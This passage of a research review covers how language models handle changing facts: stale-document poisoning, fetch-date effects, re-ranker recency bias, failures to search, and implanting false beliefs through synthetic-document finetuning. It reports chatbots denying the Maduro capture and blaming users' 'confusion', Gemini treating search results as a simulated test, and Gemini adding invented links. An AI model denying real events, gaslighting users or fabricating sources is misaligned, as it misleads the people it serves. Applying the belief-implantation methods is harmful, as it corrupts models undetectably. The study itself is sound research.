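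Turning off retrieval would not be a good solution, because models are less accurate from memory when the facts are recent. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about medical reversals without documents. They got 88% to 100% right when the reversal was long settled and 61% to 90% right when it was recent. The two sets contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

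Ahmed and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether medical recommendations were outdated, giving it the date of each recommendation and the date of the evaluation. It labelled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When separate prompts instructed it to follow the document, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly, although it had labelled every one of those documents superseded.

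### Changing only the date of the question

In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. A second experiment removed this problem by showing each model the same old document twice, with the same question and the same two possible answers. The date for which the model had to answer was before the old recommendation lapsed in one prompt, making the old answer right, and after it lapsed in the other, making the new answer right. The researchers used 50 reversals for which official sources give the exact date the old recommendation stopped applying.

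The score is the share of old answers before the change minus the share after it. A model that always switches gets a 1, and a model that ignores the date gets a 0.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

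Given only dates, the two large models switched correctly in 6 or 7 of the 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, they switched correctly in 47 to 50.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that models can apply a clear rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. The second conclusion is a little harsh, because a guideline published in 2018 may still apply in 2025, and its publication date doesn't show whether it has lapsed. Without an end date, a model could switch answers only if it recalled that the guidance had been reversed. If the prompt gives the end date, the model only has to compare two dates.

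The researchers confirmed that the large models use the date when their answers change with it. They copied a model's internal state at the question's date from the earlier prompt into the later one. This moved the model's preference back towards the old answer by almost exactly as much as changing the date itself. Some of the same components also helped the model compare ordinary numbers, so they don't seem to be specific to time.

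The position of a date matters too. In tests on Vietnam's administrative reform, *ViAdminShift* compared starting the question with an "as of" date to giving today's date in the system prompt. With reasoning off, eight models were less likely to name only the old province when the date was in the question. The drop was 74 percentage points for GPT-6 but within the margin of error for another of the eight.

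### The date on which somebody fetched a page

The date a page was fetched should rarely affect an answer, since downloading an old page does not update it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using pairs of versions of the same Wikipedia page.

One pair concerns the ice hockey player Jordan Harris. The version from 30 August 2024 lists him with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the version from 8 July 2025 with the Boston Bruins. The model sees both versions with these dates and has to say which team he plays for on 16 July 2025. The correct answer is the Bruins. Each version also carries a fetch date, which the prompt explains. In one condition, the newer version has a fetch date of 16 July, the same date as in the question, and the older version has 17 July. In the other, the researchers swap the two fetch dates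 and change nothing else.

Across 595 pages, giving the question's date to the older version lowered the accuracy of five open models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models were mostly switching to the old answer, which became 37.6 to 49.8 points more common. The researchers repeated the swap on 128 other pages, and later gave the same pages to models that reason before answering:

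| Model | Correct when the newer version has the question's date | Correct when the older version has it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 26.2% |
| Phi-4 | 50.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 64.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning off | 67.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning on | 72.1% | 60.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, reasoning on | 65.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 67.6% | 66.4% |
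| Claude Fable 5.1, high effort | 74.6% | 74.2% |

The five open models seem to treat a fetch date that matches the question's date as a sign that the page describes the world on that day. They weren't simply choosing the latest fetch date, because in the harmful condition the older version has the question's date and the newer version has the day after. They weren't simply choosing the earliest either. When the researchers used the day before the question instead of the day after, the older version became the later fetch, and accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points.

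A fetch date can affect a model's choice without exactly matching the question's date. When the two versions had fetch dates one day and seven days after the question's date, four of the five models favoured the version with the closer date. Their accuracy fell by 28.2 to 38.9 points when that was the older version. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such effect. When the fetch dates were months after the question's date, swapping them changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points. Accuracy still fell by 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question's date was written as "January 16, 2025", so the models weren't just matching identical strings of digits.

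The models also lost 92.2 to 95.7 points on 128 records about fictional organisations and people, which no model could have seen in training, so memory doesn't explain the result either. These records were very short, and without fetch dates the models answered at least 96.9% of the questions correctly.

Instructions did little to help. When the researchers told the models not to use the fetch date to choose between versions, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points. It fell by 42.2 to 57.8 points when they explained that both texts were archived versions and that fetching an old one later doesn't update it. Renaming the date field or moving it below the text didn't remove the effect. In a related comparison, a date that the prompt described as unrelated to freshness or validity changed answers about as much as the fetch date did.

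Reasoning helped some models a lot. With other settings held equal, it reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons before it answers, lost 51.8 points.

For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the changes on Wikipedia pages ranged from 0.4 to 2.3 points across high and low effort, too small to distinguish from no effect. Without the pages, the models got only 21.9% and 7.8% of the questions right at high effort, so they weren't relying on memory. On the fictional records, both scored 100% at high effort in both conditions. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points, but 99.6% of its responses in the harmful condition still contained the right answer. Most of the loss came from answers that were longer than the scoring allowed, including 21 of 256 that mentioned both the old and the new answer. Both models always reason to some extent, so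 the test can't separate the benefit of reasoning from other differences between them and the open models.

The swap is artificial, and Oh and colleagues don't estimate how often it would happen in practice. It could happen if a search tool stored a newer version of a page yesterday and downloaded an old copy today. They also tested one real fetch date, which was the same for both versions and came months after the question. Accuracy was 3.5 to 15.2 points lower with the date fields than without them, and the difference was clear in three of the five open models. A developer can avoid this by leaving the fetch date out of the prompt.

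A recent fetch doesn't guarantee that the model read the recent text. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services on web pages that the researchers could change. OpenAI's service answered about 60% of follow-up questions from the old version of a page, even though it had fetched the new version while handling the same question. The researchers suspect that the service answers from a stored copy and uses the fetch to refresh that copy for the next question.

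### Dates in search rankings

Search systems usually find more documents than a model can use, so a program called a re-ranker puts the most useful ones first. Ahmed and colleagues built one that takes account of dates. It gives each document the score

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

where similarity measures how closely the document's content matches the question, recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the text explicitly says that it supersedes something.

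They tested the re-ranker with one current and two outdated documents per question. With correct dates, it reduced stale-document poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points across four tests of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B on law and medicine. GPT-4o's rate on medical questions fell only from 62.1% to 52.9%. This may be partly because the formula adds little for a small difference in age. If the collection spans 20 years, a document that is two years newer gets only 0.05 more for recency, and an outdated document with a similarity 0.1 higher cancels that out. Without dates, the gains shrank to 4 points or less, and results got slightly worse in one of the four tests. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document.

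Language models can also act as re-rankers, and *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how dates affect their rankings. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries, then ranked them again with invented publication dates added. The passage in last place got the date 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage got 1926.

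In the second ranking, the top ten passages were newer on average for every model. The largest average shift was 4.78 years, for Llama-3-8B on one set of queries, and the smallest was 0.82 years, for Qwen2.5-72B on the other. One passage moved 95 places. In a separate test on four of the models, the researchers used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They dated the passage the model had chosen 1980 and the other 2025, and the models reversed between 9% and 25% of their choices.

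The design exaggerates what Fang and colleagues call a pronounced recency bias. The oldest dates started at the top, so any reshuffling would have made the top ten newer, even if the model ignored the dates. The test on pairs has the same weakness, because it always gives the old date to the passage the model had preferred. Repeating both tests with the dates reversed would show how much of the change was due to recency. Even without correcting for this, the shift is small, since reversing the whole list would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

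In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that re-rankers favour old passages. They used real Wikipedia text with real timestamps and wrote 7,316 queries about current facts, such as who coaches Tottenham Hotspur. Each query came with one correct passage and 50 wrong ones, some of them outdated and others from the current version of the page but without the answer.

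The 19 re-rankers scored from 24.0 to 66.3 on queries with words such as "most recent", on a scale where 100 means that the correct passage always comes first and 50 means that it always comes second. Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest on these queries, but its score fell to 58.5 when only the present tense implied that the user wanted the current fact.

Between 84% and 98% of the wrong passages that a re-ranker placed above the correct one were outdated. An and colleagues take this as evidence of a strong bias towards older, more detailed passages. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If most were, choosing at random would produce a similar percentage.

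The two studies are compatible if dates influence a ranking, but much less than the match between text and query does. In the test with invented dates, only the dates changed, so even a weak influence would be visible. In *FRESCO*, an older passage might fit the query better, which could outweigh a newer timestamp. Both studies included GPT-4o. Invented dates made its top ten 1.3 to 1.4 years newer, but around 90% of the passages it wrongly preferred in *FRESCO* were outdated.

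Giving dates more weight is only useful for facts that change. An and colleagues used an automated search to find better instructions for Qwen3-Reranker-8B. The best instruction for changing facts raised the model's score on them from 62.4 to 79.2 and lowered its score on ordinary questions with random timestamps from 60.9 to 59.4. An older method that adds a separate score for time reached 77.8 on changing facts but only 40.3 on the ordinary questions. A re-ranker therefore has to estimate how quickly a fact changes before weighting a document's date.

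### Several versions of a fact at once

After ranking, a model often receives several texts from different times. *HoH* (2025) found that outdated text lowers accuracy even when the current text is also available. Özer and Yıldız (2025), in *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict*, studied a similar problem with questions about the past, such as which team LeBron James played for in 2014. Their Temporal Wiki test pairs each question with a Wikipedia page about the subject, either from soon after the year asked about or from the latest year available. In the James example, a later page lists his newer teams as well as the old ones.

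They tested three open models. On questions each model had already answered correctly from memory, adding the page from soon after the year in question lowered accuracy to between 80% and 85%, and adding the latest page lowered it to between 76% and 78%. On questions the models had got wrong from memory, the earlier page raised accuracy to between 65% and 70%, and the latest page raised it to between 60% and 62%.

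Models did better when they sorted the facts by time before answering. A model recorded each relevant fact on the page as a subject, a relation, an object and a date, for example that James played for a certain team in a certain year, and then answered from these records alone. Accuracy rose to 90–92% on questions whose answers the models already knew and 81–83% on the others.

The gain was larger on Unified Clark, a second test in which all the news articles about a person or organisation form one long document and the model has to list every answer over time. The three models that could take in the whole document scored 39% to 47% when they read it directly and 69% to 76% with the sorted records. Özer and Yıldız say the original articles caused little trouble on their own because each generally gave only the answer that was current when it appeared.

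However, always choosing the newest document isn't a complete solution. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined two existing tests, including *HoH*, and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could do well on such tests just by picking the newest.

So Hu and colleagues built a test in which that shortcut fails. One example is about who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An old page says that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied on four wins, which was true until February 2024. A page from 2026 says that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which answers a narrower question. Another page from 2026 republishes the old claim under a new date, and a third invents a new record holder. Hu and colleagues found that tests made up mainly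 of outdated documents make the task look considerably easier than it is.

Models had similar trouble with real searches. With web search, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of questions about fast-changing facts correctly, the best score among 13 models. To find out why the leading models failed, the researchers gave them the right documents alone and then added the other search results. Conflicting documents were a bigger problem than missing ones, as the models often found everything they needed but relied on other documents.

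### What a bare date is worth

A date is easy to fake because the author or publisher of a page writes it. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) measured the age of web pages using dates from tags in each page's code and from the visible text, all of which the site's owner can edit. Owners also have a reason to make pages look new, since search engines often rank newer pages higher. Fang and colleagues point out that fixing a typo can be enough to reset a page's "last updated" date.

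Accurate dates can mislead too. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) warns that a newly published page may describe an expired policy or a superseded version. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a page may also keep its original publication date after someone adds later news. Its forecasting system therefore has a model check the content of each search result for later events, rather than relying on the date alone.

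A recent date adds little credibility to a claim that a fact has changed. If 90% of genuine reports have a recent date and forgers always add one, then by Bayes' rule a recent date multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9, making it slightly less likely. A recent date does mean the model can't check the change from memory, but that is so whether the claim is true or false. The dates in the WikiRecentChanges prompts likewise raised acceptance of both true and false claims.

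An old date is more useful than a recent one, because few people gain anything by making a page look older than it is. At the rates of change given earlier, a three-year-old document that was accurate when written still has a 70% chance of being right about a company's chief executive, but only a 47% chance of being right about a basketball player's team. For somebody's birthplace, a three-year-old article is as good as a new one because the fact doesn't change.

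The model should also compare an old document's date with its own training cutoff. If the cutoff is the end of 2024 and an article from 2022 names a different chief executive from the one the model learned, what the model learned is probably newer, and the article is a poor reason to abandon it. A model in the poisoning test was in roughly the same position when it had learned about a reversal and then read the old advice.

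## Why do models sometimes reject real news as fake?

In the best-documented cases, a model rejected real news because it treated its training cutoff as the present and didn't search for newer information. Experiments show that models often fail to search when they should. Some models also seem to suspect a joke or a test, but the evidence comes from a few users, most of them writing about Google's Gemini models.

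### Two denials

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, had early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account of trying to persuade it that the year was 2025. When he gave it articles and images, it replied that he was trying to trick it and had made them with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake. Karpathy then realised he had left the Google Search tool off. After he turned it on, the model searched the internet and accepted that he was right.

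On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a CJR article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The version WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the user's "confusion" on causes such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

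Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the capture and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. Its answer included the false claim that no US invasion had led to Maduro's capture, when one already had. It also included the claim that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which CJR calls technically accurate. That is too generous, because the date didn't apply to the claim about the invasion.

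ChatGPT received only a question and made the mistake of answering from memory without checking. Gemini 3 was given articles and images but explained them away. That is closer to the opposite of what Wallat and colleagues found, which was that most models accepted whatever paragraph they received.

### The wrong year

Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version of Gemini 3 with an out-of-date system prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, because other users had the same trouble when the prompt gave the right date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit some of her work. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as the future, her nonfiction as fiction and GPT-5 as a model that didn't exist. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this. Van Adrichem and colleagues found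 a similar inconsistency in other models, which could repeat the date in their prompt but used verb tenses that implied another year.

The problem continued into 2026. *Gemini's hypothetical present* (2026), a user's post from February, describes Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning with search turned on. When the user asked who leads the Department of War, Gemini's reasoning described 2026 search results that mentioned a second Trump term as a sign of "alternate reality or satire", but the model still correctly answered Pete Hegseth. The user says Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after spending a lot of time treating the present as a hypothetical.

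These reports are fairly good evidence that Gemini had the wrong year, since its reasoning repeatedly mentions the date. The product a model runs in also matters. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the web app gave the right date while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, kept giving the year as 2024. A reply attributed the difference to the app's search and other tools.

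All of this comes from users who posted because something odd had happened, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. Google also shows users only a summary of the reasoning.

### Surprising events

A second possible cause is that some real events sound made up. This is harder to establish from Gemini's reasoning, because every event it described as surprising also had a date it treated as being in the future. Separating the two causes would require giving a model ordinary and extraordinary reports with the same date. The nearest experimental evidence is from Wu and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to adopt an altered value the further it was from the truth.

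Some doubt was reasonable in Maduro's case, because the United States rarely seizes foreign presidents. If the chance of his being seized between the cutoff and the question was 0.1%, and the user's question was as strong evidence as one ordinary news report, the earlier calculation for a near-fixed fact gives a probability of about 8%. A model could reasonably withhold belief at 8%, but that is much too high for it to answer "That didn't happen".

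A search would have settled whether Maduro had been captured. If he had, it would have found reports from several major outlets, say, 99% of the time. If he hadn't, it might have found such reports 0.1% of the time. Finding them would raise the probability that he had been captured from 8% to about 99%, and finding none would lower it to about 0.1%. More extraordinary events get more coverage, so the claims that sound least likely are often the easiest to check.

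### Suspicion of a trick or a test

*Gemini's hypothetical present* describes asking Gemini about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. In its reasoning, Gemini concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that somebody was testing how it handled information about the future.

The suspicion appears in the text, but its cause is conjecture. Blair speculates that Google trained the model too heavily on evaluations, so it learned to treat everything as a test. A commenter on the February post wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Neither offers evidence favouring one explanation over the other.

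The suspicion of being tested has some basis, because researchers do give models false dates and invented news. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models that it was 1900, and half of the paragraphs in WikiRecentChanges were false. A model that responds as though it is in such a test in effect treats false claims of change as common, which makes it more likely to reject even a true report, as with the planted announcements about chief executives. This is a mistake in ordinary use, where false claims are less common than in tests.

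Suspicion of the user can also make a model impossible to correct. If Gemini assumed that Karpathy could and would forge any article he needed, it would expect to see the same articles whether or not the year was 2025. Each article would then multiply the odds by 1, so even a hundred would change nothing. A search gives the model evidence that the user did not choose, which is probably why it worked for Karpathy. Searching doesn't always work, though. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* quotes another user who says that Gemini doubted its search results too.

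### Why a chatbot with search may not use it

On 5 January, two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributes the earlier error to inconsistent decisions about when to search rather than to stale data.

That seems to be what changed between the two answers, though the evidence is a single repeat, and OpenAI could have adjusted the search settings in between. But the model would also have avoided the denial without searching if its knowledge had been recent enough to include the raid.

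Models don't search the web for every question because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait. According to CJR, an automated system decides whether to search based on the question and its context. The companies don't disclose how these systems work, so outsiders can't say exactly why one failed. The system may have wrongly treated the training data as enough to answer the question.

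A Perplexity spokesman gave WIRED a more specific explanation. He said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer and possibly to rely on old data. He didn't say what triggered the flag. If it was the strangeness of the event, the system used less computing power on the kind of claim that most needed checking.

WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with a training cutoff. The Tow Center calls them a product defect, because companies advertise live search as the remedy for this limitation. The Tow Center's argument is stronger, since users can't see whether the system has run a search.

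Similar complaints continued after January. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool reports that Gemini was converting a website to another format when it offered to add references for some statements about a war. It added invented links, then explained why it had treated 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same user several current, high-quality links. Each of these accounts comes from a single user.

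### BlindToChange

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the failure to search. It tested whether AI agents, here models that can decide whether to search the web, notice recent changes that a user doesn't mention. For example, someone planning a trip to Normandy may not know that the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and found the closure when asked whether the museum was open, but it recommended the museum without checking when asked for an itinerary.

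Phukan and colleagues built the test from 2,078 deaths of public figures and 751 departures from office, all taken from Wikidata. These changes happened between February and June 2026, after every cutoff the developers had reported. Each change is paired with a direct question and a request that depends on the change without mentioning it. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive, and the request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a book on programming languages.

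An agent passes the second part if it doesn't recommend the dead person or the former officeholder. It could also pass by luck, so the researchers first gave the model each request three times with search off, and kept only the requests for which it recommended that person every time. Because of this selection, each model scores zero on its own set of requests without search. Another model marked the answers, and its marks matched a human marker's at least 98.5% of the time.

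The test covered eight models at low and high reasoning settings. All eight ran in a common setup with the same search tool, and six also ran with their developers' own search tools. The table gives results for the common setup.

| Model | Deaths: asked directly, high effort | Deaths: unprompted, low effort | Deaths: unprompted, high effort | Departures: unprompted, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
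| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.0% | 26.5% | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 35.5% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 31.0% | 77.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100.0% | 77.5% | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100.0% | No result | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100.0% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% |

At high effort, the models almost always found a death when asked about it, but most still recommended a dead person in 13% to 40% of the unprompted cases. The developers' own tools didn't solve the problem. With them, the median gap between the two scores fell from 40.5 points at low effort to 27.5 at high effort for deaths, and from 18.7 to 15.0 for departures from office.

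Models also sometimes failed on direct questions. With its own search tool and reasoning turned off, Qwen3.7-Max correctly said only 21.0% of the time that a person had died. Some of its other answers may have been evasive or uncertain rather than denials, because the test marks those as wrong too. This part of the test is still the closest to ChatGPT's denial about Maduro.

These models failed even though the common setup's system prompt gave them today's date and their cutoff, and told them to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches on 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right almost 80% of the time, close to the other models.

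Phukan and colleagues sorted the agents' failures by what each agent had searched for and found. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort, at least 75% of the failures on deaths came from agents that either didn't search or ran only searches that couldn't have revealed the death. For example, when asked for a British artist to commission for a digital landscape, Qwen3.7-Max searched for David Hockney's iPad pictures and recommended him, though he had died in June.

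Other failures happened after a sensible search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether Ed Iskenderian, a maker of racing car parts, was alive, but found only stories about his 103rd and 104th birthdays. GLM-5.1 found a *Sports Illustrated* report that the quarterback Craig Morton had died, but still recommended him.

More reasoning helped almost entirely because it made agents search. On claims about deaths, raising reasoning effort from low to high reduced failures from missing or unrelated searches by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

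The researchers suspect that models check who holds an office more often than whether someone is still alive because offices change hands routinely, while deaths are rare. That may explain the models' behavior but doesn't justify it, because many of the requests ask for veterans of a field, who are more likely to have died. Roughly one in ten American men aged 85 dies within a year, about the rate at which companies replace their chief executives. For a man of 104 the chance is several times higher, so birthday stories from the previous year were not enough to assume he was still alive.

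The failure rates cover only cases where a model consistently recommends the wrong person from memory. Of 10,390 requests about deaths, Claude Opus 4.7 recommended the dead person in all three trials for 935, or 9%. Its 40% failure rate at high effort is a share of those 935 requests, so the risk for a typical recommendation request is much lower. *BlindToChange* also leaves out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which may search more readily.

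Telling an agent to verify everything would probably help, but it would be a lot of work. An agent that recommends inviting someone assumes that the person is alive, and it would have to list such unstated assumptions for every candidate and every replacement. Phukan and colleagues suggest choosing checks by how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it. Even that would miss some changes. If a drought has driven the animals away from a safari park, an agent that checks only whether the park is open will still recommend it.

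### What general suspicion costs

Making models more suspicious of any claim they can't confirm from memory would help protect against fabricated updates, but it would also produce more denials like ChatGPT's, because models can't confirm genuine updates from memory either.

In the earlier example of chief executives, with 1,000 companies and a cutoff 18 months ago, a model reading ordinary news would see about 148 true reports of a new chief executive and 8 false ones. Rejecting all of them would prevent 8 errors and cause 148, which makes sense only if believing a false report does about 18 times as much harm as denying a true one. If somebody had planted false announcements about half of the companies that kept their chief executives, there would be about 418 false reports and the same 148 true ones, and rejecting them all would prevent more errors than it caused.

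A model with some ability to spot fabrications would do better than a blanket rule, but perhaps not by enough. The models in *One Fabrication Is Enough* flagged 97.9% of fabricated passages and 45.7% of genuine ones. At those rates, a model that rejected whatever it flagged would reject all 8 false reports in ordinary news, but also about 68 true ones.

A denial can also do more damage than an admission of ignorance. Besides failing to confirm the raid, ChatGPT and Perplexity suggested that the user had fallen for misinformation. The Tow Center warns that such answers could persuade people that they have been manipulated when they haven't.

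Rejecting real news as fake matters most when the evidence is already in dispute. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, most of them children. Iran's foreign minister later posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-generated (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, Gemini and Grok attributed the photograph to the aftermath of disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers used satellite images to confirm that it was authentic. The chatbots may have matched it to older pictures of graves, so this isn't clear evidence that they rejected the news as fake, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the photograph could cite their answers.

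Chatbots also make mistakes about fakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in August that several models gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of these errors came after Full Fact had published articles correcting the claims, which a search could have found. More suspicion might have helped with those fakes, but it would have given Gemini and Grok one more reason to reject the photograph from Minab.

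## Does a model that repeats a claimed change also believe it?

A model that repeats a claimed change often doesn't believe it. It can give a document's answer to a direct question, then drop that answer when challenged or return to the old fact when the question changes. Training a model on thousands of documents gets much closer to belief than putting one document in its context, and works especially well for events after the training cutoff. Even then, the model may still confirm the old fact as well as the new one.

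Suppose a model reads that Juan Soto has joined the Mets and then names the Mets as his team. If it believes this, it should also say he plays his home games at Citi Field, keep its answer when a user asks whether it is sure, and represent the claim internally much as it represents other facts it knows. Most experiments on whether models accept updates test only whether the model repeats the changed fact.

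### Three tests of belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested all three. They tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, each with several paragraphs of supporting detail, and compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts asserting the claim, and the researchers kept the most convincing one.
- **Direct weight edits.** A method called AlphaEdit changed a small part of the model to link a subject to a new answer, such as cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F.
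- **Synthetic document finetuning.** Another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Researchers tested whether the model used a claim in further inferences by giving it tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Models given the claims through prompting or document training passed these tests for most claims. Directly edited models mostly failed, and the edits often planted one piece of the story without the rest.

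Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against it over four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment in 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution, which they had actually rejected. The prompted model first said that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. When the researchers attributed this answer to another model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with it, the prompted model replied that 59% had voted against the amendment. The model trained on documents still gave the false result.

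Longer reasoning didn't usually make Qwen3-32B reject the trained claims either. When it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens, it switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases.

For the internal test, they trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. After either prompting or document training, the classifier usually labeled the false claim true and the correct fact false. They then made the test stricter by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and training classifiers to find any pattern that separated the two. These classifiers identified most of the false claims. That doesn't prove the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifiers may have detected traces of those words.

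### Events on either side of the cutoff

The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense. The stricter classifiers had the most trouble with the news:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result after document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Syria's government crushed the December 2024 uprising | Classifiers missed all of them |
| Event shortly before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Classifiers missed three of five |
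| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Classifiers caught them |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Classifiers caught them |

Events after the cutoff were easier to implant than contradictions of settled knowledge. Across all 24 claims, the probability the original model assigned to the false version, when choosing between it and the true one, explained about 60% of the variation in how well the claim was implanted, on most measures. When training documents carried a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, the notice weakened only the most absurd claims. The more plausible ones were implanted almost as well as without it.

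The result for events after the cutoff is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Slocum and colleagues picked real events that were surprising, so the false version was often that nothing much had changed, and the original model already tended to give that answer. They also scored only the questions the model answered. On direct questions about these events, the original model declined to answer about half the time, and the trained model declined 20% of the time.

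There were only five such events, and one on the paper's list, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, really happened. The list may give the true version of that event by mistake.

Still, the direction of the result makes sense, since a model has learned nothing about the period after its cutoff that a new claim would have to displace. The result also means that inspecting a model's internal state may be least useful for finding fabricated updates that the model has been trained on.

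### A claim that stays attached to its source

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, studied bare facts placed in a marked part of the system prompt. They counted a model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source. An ordinary Qwen3-8B believed the facts 9% of the time on simple questions. When it acted on a fact, it almost always cited the prompt. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were also more prominent in its internal state than when the prompt contained no fact.

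The researchers then trained the model on documents about 10,000 invented facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the prompt. This raised the belief rate for facts it hadn't trained on to 86%. The rate was lower for facts dated after the cutoff. The trained model had no knowledge of those events, so it still tended to attribute them to the prompt.

The ordinary model may be less sceptical than the 9% figure makes it look, because a model can attribute a claim to a source and still believe it. "According to the article you gave me, Soto plays for the Mets" is a good answer about something a model can't check, and it lets the user judge the source.

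The internal evidence from the two studies also conflicts, since Slocum and colleagues' ordinary classifier classified prompted claims as true. They used a much larger model and long, persuasive prompts, so how a claim is presented may matter a good deal.

### Confirming both the old fact and the new one

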